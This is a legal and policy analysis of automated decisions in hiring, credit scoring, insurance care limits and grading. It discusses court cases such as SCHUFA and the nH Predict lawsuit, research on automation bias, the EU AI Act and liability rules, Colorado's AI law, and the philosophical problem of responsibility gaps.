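New York City has tried to address the problem without waiting for lawsuits. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and to notify candidates. The audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as the four-fifths rule does, but they do not cover age or disability, which were two of Mobley's three original grounds.

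The city has also enforced the law poorly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of the audits that employers had posted. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. Thirty days of unlawful use could cost at most $44,000, which might be insignificant to a large employer.

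California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, are closer to Lin's approach. They apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if software does the screening. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether a company tested for bias and what it did about the results, so a company that never tested would find it harder to claim that it had been careful.

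Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. In October, Connecticut ruled out using automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim. Employers there can still offer evidence of anti-bias testing, but the state's human rights commission decides whether to consider it. Colorado's AI law and the EU's AI Act give vendors and employers separate duties.

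Two applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring software company, in California in January 2026 under consumer-reporting law rather than discrimination law. In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, they allege that the company compiled profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people the right to see reports that companies compile about them for employers and to dispute errors.

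If a court accepts that an applicant score is such a report, applicants could ask to see it without first having to prove bias. They could then correct errors such as a missing qualification or a job that belonged to someone else. But disputing errors would do little for an older applicant whose data was accurate and whose score was low because the model gave higher scores to people who resembled the current staff.

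## Credit scores and care limits that a person signs off

Eightfold's rejected applicants want an American court to let them see and dispute their scores. A woman in Germany, known in court papers as OQ, asked for something similar after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores, but said that the individual factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

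The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be a decision.

### When a score is a decision

The answer determined whether SCHUFA had to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person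 ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court* (2023) explains that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might owe it to her, but lenders generally don't have it. A lender could also have an employee sign each refusal, then argue that a person had made the decision and Article 22 did not apply.

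On 7 December 2023 the court closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The judges read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

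As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on that last finding of fact. Suppose that 100 people with the same low score apply to each of two banks. One bank refuses 97, while the other asks for payslips and refuses 60. SCHUFA has done the same calculation for both, but the first bank clearly draws strongly on the score and the second may not. SCHUFA's legal duties therefore depend on how its customers behave, which seems odd, but it sells scores for this purpose and can ask lenders how they use them. The American judge in the Workday case dealt with a similar division of labour by treating the vendor as the employers' agent.

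The ruling did not ban credit scoring. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts that it does, because the German provision covers how companies use a score but not how an agency produces one.

### An explanation that a customer can use

In a later case, the CJEU considered what a scored person is entitled to know. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract that would have cost €10 a month, because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was especially puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful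 information, or at least to explain properly why it couldn't. Another Austrian court had to enforce that decision and asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on its ruling of 27 February 2025, a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure it actually used, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

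A credit agency might tell a man that he would have passed the credit check if his file didn't show one unpaid bill. If the bill belongs to someone else, he can dispute it. A list of 40 variables and their weights would be more complete, but he might never notice the mistake by reading it.

Dun & Bradstreet cannot avoid giving an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the protected information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

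These rights belong to the person being scored, but an explanation could also help a bank employee who has to approve or refuse a loan. Without an explanation, the employee has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

### nH Predict and the date a patient should leave

Staff at NaviHealth, an American company that manages care for health insurers, knew much more about their patients than a bank employee knows about a borrower. Some say their managers discouraged them from using that knowledge.

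Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth's nH Predict software, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. NaviHealth works for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health scheme for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

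The software bases its prediction on how long earlier patients stayed, which is only a proxy for how long they needed care. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the hospital risk score that predicted cost, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some patients go home early because they can't pay or have poor insurance. A model trained on their records may predict that similar patients need less care.

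Frances Walter, who was 85, went into a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. She could not yet dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

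In 2020, Dolores Millam, a UnitedHealthcare customer with a broken leg, was predicted to need 15 days of care. The insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She went home in late October, after nearly three months, with a bill of almost $40,000. On 25 November a judge ordered the insurer to pay in full. Both judges found that the patients should have had coverage, but neither was asked whether nH Predict had caused the denials.

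The evidence about targets comes from internal documents and former employees. In 2022 NaviHealth told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the total days that nH Predict projected. In 2023 it lowered the figure to less than 1%. One case manager had 27 patients when STAT visited. If the software predicted 17 days for each, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days across all 27. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week could put the case manager over the limit, unless another patient left early.

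Former case managers told STAT that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. She said that when a 78-year-old man could not climb stairs by his predicted date, a manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom.

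UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. But a company-wide target still puts pressure on individual cases, because extra days for any patient count towards it.

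### What the lawsuit has and has not established

Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT reported the targets. They accuse the companies of using nH Predict in place of doctors to decide how much care to cover.

Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed two of their seven claims to proceed in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He dismissed the other five because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith, rest on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about patients' care.

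Medicare patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeal before they can sue, and none of these patients had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth kept sending new denials to people who won their appeals, and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. If so, hardly anyone could finish the process. He had to assume at this point in the case that the allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish that the company did any of this.

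| Disputed question | Plaintiffs' allegation | UnitedHealth's answer | Decided yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did nH Predict replace doctors' judgement? | Yes | No, only medical directors deny coverage, and they do not rely on it | No |
| Did staff have to follow it? | Yes, or risk dismissal | Denies this | No |
| Were its predictions inaccurate? | Yes, because patients win over 90% of appeals against denied claims | Denies this | No |
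| Did the company frustrate appeals? | Yes, with repeated denials | Denies this | No, but the judge assumed it was true in 2025 |

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal.

The company gave its fullest account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026). NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer each doubtful case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who reviews the patient's records. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan for discharge, for example by arranging help at home, and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

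Those review dates mean the prediction could affect when a doctor has to consider ending a patient's coverage, even if the doctor never looks at the prediction and the rest of the company's account is true. STAT also found records in which a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer qualified. That is evidence against the claim that medical directors do not rely on the tool, although one case from 2019 cannot show what they usually do.

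In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce more documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also hand over its AI review board's documents on the tool and records of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors. It does not have to produce the source code or data. The order expressly leaves open whether NaviHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

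The same order cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. That fits the plaintiffs' account, but the insurer brought in a new company, new staff and new software at the same time, so the increase alone does not show how much the software contributed.

In its most recent ruling, a procedural one on 1 September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs had objected that the company was raising a new defence over a year late. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the ruling, denies the main allegations and notes that the court has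 not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover other patients.

### How often people correct a machine

Both SCHUFA and UnitedHealth say that a person or another company makes the final decision. This offers protection only as far as people notice when a system is wrong and are willing to overrule it. Psychologists call relying too much on a machine's output *automation bias*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A doctor who ends a patient's care because of a mistaken prediction makes an error of commission. The hospital doctors were never asked to review their sickest low-scoring patients, so they could only make errors of omission.

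In a 2025 University of Washington study of hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI*, people received recommendations from an AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates. Even as a maximum rather than an average, 90% is a serious problem for employers who say that their recruiters will correct a biased tool.

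Specialists doing familiar work give in to an AI's advice less often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI, the advice moved their estimates across an important 25% threshold 67 times. It corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments with AI. Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

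That 7% probably understates the problem, because in many of the 560 assessments the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate would be higher among only the cases in which bad advice contradicted a correct estimate.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases (143 cases), and the cadets did so in 3.9% (20 cases). But the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice, so their caution may sometimes have led them to reject it.

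*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a similar pattern across earlier research. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the other nine paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Those workers had little reason to check the AI carefully, so their results may not apply well to a nurse or a loan officer.

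The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to fix an AI's mistakes if correcting them took extra work. People who had a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer mistakes. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, even though those most need correcting.

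### What makes a review worth having

The most practical remedy is to have reviewers reach their own decisions before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. The medical experts in the tumour study decided first, so reviewers who see the prediction first may defer to it more often than those experts did.

Explanations are less dependable because they can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong. They seem to reduce over-reliance only if checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. A loan officer can quickly check whether an unpaid bill belongs to an applicant, but has nothing to check if the explanation is only that the applicant resembles past borrowers who defaulted.

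Reviewers also need time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a heavy workload turns review into rubber-stamping when people have to approve every decision. The NaviHealth case manager with 27 patients had as many as 40 in one recent week, and told STAT it was impossible to process everything correctly.

But former NaviHealth employees reported a main problem that none of this research describes. They were trained clinicians who knew their patients, and they often thought the prediction was wrong, but they say they followed it because they could lose their jobs for disagreeing. Hiding the prediction until they had formed their own opinion would not have helped, since they already had one. If their account is right, the company could have improved their reviews most by dropping the target.

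The bank employee who handles an application like OQ's has little to review if they see only the score and not the reasons for it. Nobody has alleged that German banks punish staff for lending to people with low scores.

### Testing the moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" as an ironic comparison with a car's crumple zone, which protects the person inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it at the expense of the person nearest to it. The term also fits the Uber safety driver's case. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the public criticism fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly the plane by hand after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off.

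For a case to fit the idea, someone must have had little control and taken blame that belonged elsewhere. SCHUFA's case meets the first condition at most. A bank employee may have had almost no say in the refusal, but nobody blamed one. SCHUFA pointed to its customers as companies, not to their employees, and a bank can set its own cutoff, ask for more evidence or stop using the score. The risk was that neither organisation would be held responsible, though each had real control over part of the decision.

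NaviHealth's coordinators fit much better, at least by STAT's account. They could not deny care, and when they asked for more days of care, their superiors usually refused. But they had to visit patients and tell families what was coming, which the executives who set the target never had to do. Some relatives screamed at Lynch, who told them she was only a messenger.

The medical directors are a harder case because they had the formal power to approve more care. In 2021 a NaviHealth supervisor told staff that one of these doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company says it was unaware of such complaints and trains its doctors to read every document. A doctor who cuts off someone's care without reading the file deserves blame, whatever the workload. If managers gave doctors more files than they could read, the managers deserve blame too.

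In the lawsuit, the medical directors' signatures protect the company in another way. UnitedHealth promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so its defence to the contract claim is stronger the more clearly a doctor made each one. The company can then argue that any wrong denial was a doctor's mistake, though the plaintiffs have sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiaries but no individual doctors. The pay and performance records that the court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show how free those doctors were to disagree.

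## European and American laws that assign duties by role

UnitedHealth's patients can argue that clinicians should have decided about their care, but only because the company's insurance documents promised it. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for many systems that score people. It divides this and other duties between the company that builds a system (the designer, which the Act calls the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the operator, which the Act calls the "deployer").

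### What the AI Act requires of each

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include software that helps decide admissions or is intended to "evaluate learning outcomes" (text reproduced by SpringLex, 2024). In employment they include recruitment and selection tools, and in finance they include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that such systems can shape a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living. A designer can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, but must document why.

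The table shows the main duties. Most of them appear in two online copies of the legal text, the European Commission's *Article 26* and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

| Subject | Designer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identifies and reduces foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Assesses the effect on people's rights before first use, if it is a public body, provides public services, scores credit or prices life or health insurance |
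| Instructions | Writes them, including the system's purpose and limits | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Builds in ways to understand, override and stop the system | Appoints people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
| Data | Checks the training and test data | Checks the input data, as far as it controls them |
| Monitoring | Tracks performance after sale and corrects faults | Watches the system, reports serious incidents and stops using it if it presents a risk |
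| Records | Keeps technical documentation | Keeps the system's logs for at least six months |
| People affected | No direct duty under these rules | Tells them it is using the system, and explains the system's role in a decision if they ask |

Private employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but they have to assess its effect on people's rights only if they provide public services. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them.

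One of the designer's data duties is to examine its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, including its choice of proxy. A company that used medical spending as a proxy for medical need would have to address that assumption in its records. But for systems in education, employment and credit, the designer checks its own compliance before selling. The Act currently requires a check by an outside body only for some biometric systems, so a regulator may not read the designer's records until something has gone wrong.

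The European Commission's *Article 14*, on oversight, requires designers to supply systems that let reviewers understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and disregard an output. The operator must give those reviewers real authority. A company that disciplined staff for departing from a prediction, as former NaviHealth employees allege, would struggle to show that it had given them that authority.

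The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division for putting the duty to address automation bias mainly on designers, and for not dealing adequately with the design and working conditions that cause it. The criticism is persuasive because a designer can warn reviewers about over-reliance, but only the operator decides how many cases they get in a day.

### When an operator takes over the designer's duties

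According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, an operator becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The same applies if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The operator then has every duty in the designer's column of the table.

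The original designer is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily add that condition to its terms. A small employer that ignored it would have duties it could not practically meet. That may be a good reason not to use the chatbot, but only if the employer knows the rule.

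It can also be hard to tell when a purpose has changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is hard to identify in the first place.

For a system that is already high-risk, a new purpose matters only if it amounts to a substantial modification. Standard Intelligence, in a guide for businesses, reads the definition of that term as including changes to the intended purpose. But the definition refers to a change to the system, so it is unclear whether an operator who uses the same software for something new has made a substantial modification.

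### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law a few days before the deadline. The new date for systems in education, employment and credit is 2 December 2027. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

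A designer that has sold even one copy of a system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements until it changes the design significantly. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it also gives them a reason to delay significant improvements, including ones that would make a system fairer. Designers and operators of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

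The delay also affects the right to an explanation. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026 and that lawmakers did not postpone the article containing this right. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the article that defines such systems. People may therefore be unable to rely on the right before December 2027.

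### Compensation for defective software

Authorities will be able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking most of these duties. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. None of that money goes to the person harmed, and the AI Act gives that person no right to compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive imposes liability for some kinds of harm without requiring proof of fault, as did the 1985 rules it replaces. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026, but only to products that reach the market after that date. A directive binds governments, so anyone suing a private company must rely on the national law that implements it. If a country misses the deadline, its judges can interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, but they can't apply the directive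 itself against the company.

The directive covers software, including AI systems used online, but not free, open-source software supplied outside a business. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. Makers can normally avoid liability for a defect that appeared after sale, unless it came from software or updates they still controlled.

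Suppose an insulin pump adjusts its doses as it learns a patient's habits, and one night it gives her far too much. She has to prove that the pump was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. If she makes a plausible case, a judge can order the maker to disclose evidence. The judge must presume a defect if the maker refuses to disclose it, if the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The judge must also presume a defect or a causal link if the pump's technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that the one in question is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

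The maker may also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim on their own, so a rejected job applicant or borrower would usually get nothing. The directive does cover harm like K.G.M.'s depression, but a European in her position would still have to show that the feed was a defective product and that it had made her ill. The publishers in Munich could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim.

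In *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*, BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, counts the revision among its successes. The revision is a considerable improvement for people with physical injuries, but AI systems used for grading, hiring and lending mostly cause other kinds of harm.

### The AI Liability Directive that the Commission dropped

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of those other harms. It would have applied to ordinary fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss or discrimination where national law allows them.

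The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the judge would have presumed that it had broken the duty at issue. The proposal would also have let judges presume that a company's fault had influenced the system's output. For example, a rejected job applicant might prove that an employer had ignored the instructions for a hiring tool, but be unable to show that this was why the tool scored her badly. A judge could have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely, and the employer would have had to disprove it. The applicant would still have had to show that she was rejected because of the low score.

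Under the proposal, therefore, no one would have had to pay unless they were at fault. Some consumer groups criticised it because people would still have had to prove that a company had been careless with technology they could not inspect. Businesses argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough, and that a third law would add cost and uncertainty.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in the European Parliament, had wanted to keep it. The businesses' argument is weak for financial loss and discrimination, since the AI Act provides no compensation and the product rules don't cover these harms.

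### What the Digital Services Act requires of feeds

The main EU rules on how social media feeds rank posts are in the Digital Services Act of 2022. The AI Act does not include these feeds on its high-risk list.

A platform that uses a recommender must explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language in its terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters. Small companies are exempt. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows would normally qualify.

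A platform can meet the disclosure duty without publishing its numerical weights. It might state that it favours posts likely to draw replies, which is less detailed than X's published code. The rule also lets the company choose the objective. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the serious risks their recommenders create for society and have outside auditors check their work. They face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Users can seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, but the Act gives no such right to someone who never used the platform, such as the stranger threatened because of a post.

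### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that also divided duties between designers and operators, which it called "developers" and "deployers". Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by high-risk systems, including those used in education, employment and lending. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's uses, data and limits. Deployers had to assess the system's impact every year, give people reasons for an unfavourable decision, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so affected people could not sue under it.

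Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. In April, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to challenge the act (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 14 May, the state repealed and replaced the act (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*).

Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) says Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, is narrower and starts on 1 January 2027. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), the focus shifts from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Enforcement may not begin immediately, since Mills reported in October that it was suspended after xAI's lawsuit.

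The attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them later that month. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before they took effect, and that the state had not estimated the cost. The attorney general had said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, or a grace period.

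The Chamber also thinks the draft goes beyond the statute by presuming that software has materially influenced a decision. If the presumption is too narrow, operators could avoid the law by having someone sign each decision. SCHUFA's scores raised the same risk. But a presumption that is too broad could cover software that hardly affected the decision.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* adds that technology, banking and other business groups complained of possible conflicts with existing laws. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. The businesses' complaint about timing is reasonable, since nobody can comply with rules that aren't final yet. But another twelve months would delay Colorado's duties until around the end of 2027, more than three and a half years after the first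 law passed.

### A pupil who loses a university place

An invented case shows how these laws fit together. In 2028 a state school in an EU country buys a new grading tool. According to its instructions, the tool is for feedback on practice essays, and a teacher must read any essay before a mark counts. Because it is short of staff, the school uses the tool's marks as final coursework grades without a teacher reading the essays. A pupil writes a good essay in an unusual style and gets 58. Her university offer requires 65, so she loses her place. Months later a teacher reads the essay and gives it 72. She starts university a year late, which costs her €12,000.

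The school has broken its duties under the AI Act to follow the instructions and to assign a capable person to oversee the tool. As a public body, it also had to assess the tool's effect on pupils' rights before first using it, and an assessment that covered only practice essays would be out of date.

The company that built the tool is harder to judge. It had to consider foreseeable misuse, and it could easily have foreseen that a school without enough teachers would treat practice marks as real ones. A warning in the instructions may not be enough if the company could have made the tool show comments without a mark, or require a teacher's confirmation. Its defence would be weaker still if its sales staff knew schools were using the tool this way.

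The school probably does not become the provider under the rule on changed purposes, because a tool that evaluates learning, even to guide practice, is normally high-risk already. It would become the provider only if its new use counted as a substantial modification. If the school had used a general chatbot to grade the essays, it would have become the provider and taken on all the designer's duties.

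| Law | Could she recover the €12,000? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No | It provides for fines, complaints and explanations, but no compensation |
| Product Liability Directive | No | Her loss is purely financial |
| AI Liability Directive | Perhaps, if it had passed | It would have helped her prove a claim under national law |
| Digital Services Act | No | The grading tool is not an online platform |
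| Colorado's 2024 law, if she lived there | No | Only the attorney general could enforce it |
| EU data protection law | Perhaps | It restricts fully automated decisions and allows claims for financial loss |
| National negligence or state liability law | Perhaps | She must prove fault, and some countries limit claims for financial loss |

Data protection law may offer her the best chance, because no teacher took part in the decision. The school could answer that national law allowed automated marking, with suitable safeguards. If the school had broken the rules, it would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for her loss.

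In a negligence claim, ignoring the instructions would be good evidence of fault. The school might reply that a teacher would also have given the essay a low mark, and her best answer is the later mark of 72. The AI Liability Directive would have suited her case well, because it specifically covered operators who ignored a high-risk system's instructions. If no teacher had reread the essay, the directive's presumption could have made up for the missing evidence.

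If losing the place had made her clinically depressed, she could sue the company that made the tool, because the Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. She would still have to persuade a judge that a wrong mark made the tool unsafe, which is hard to argue about software that grades essays.

She first needs to find out what happened. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can ask the school for a clear explanation of the tool's role in its decision. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation. If the school answered truthfully, she would learn that no teacher had read her essay. She can also complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, which could investigate the school and the company.

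Having a teacher review her grade before the university's deadline would have helped the student more than any of these claims. The AI Act entitles her to an explanation, but not to a new decision. Colorado's 2024 law would have required an appeal to a human where feasible, if her grade counted as a decision about an educational opportunity. Its replacement also provides for "meaningful human review", and Crenshaw suggests that this should be among the first of the new duties to take effect if the state phases them in.

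## Whether anyone is to blame when no one foresaw the output

In the invented case, the pupil could blame the school because it ignored its instructions. Suppose instead that the school had followed them and the company had tested its tool carefully, but the tool had still given her good essay a bad mark for reasons nobody could have predicted. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to blame anyone for such an outcome, and that learning machines would make such outcomes more common.

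### Matthias's argument

Matthias writes that the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this sort. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but the maker is to blame if the candle explodes.

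Matthias thinks that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has four steps:

1. It is just to blame someone for a result only if she had control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, in response to its surroundings.
3. Its manufacturer and operator therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
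4. So it is unjust to blame either of them for what it does there.

Society must then either give up learning machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

He supports the claim about prediction with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every instruction can find and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it. In reinforcement learning, a system may keep learning by trial and error after it is put into use, so its makers have to allow some errors.

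One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic how to keep waiting times low. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer is not responsible for the wait, though it might be at fault for selling such elevators without a proper warning.

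### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias describes only one of four kinds of responsibility gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why she made a diagnosis |
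| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers or managers who consider only the technical benefits |

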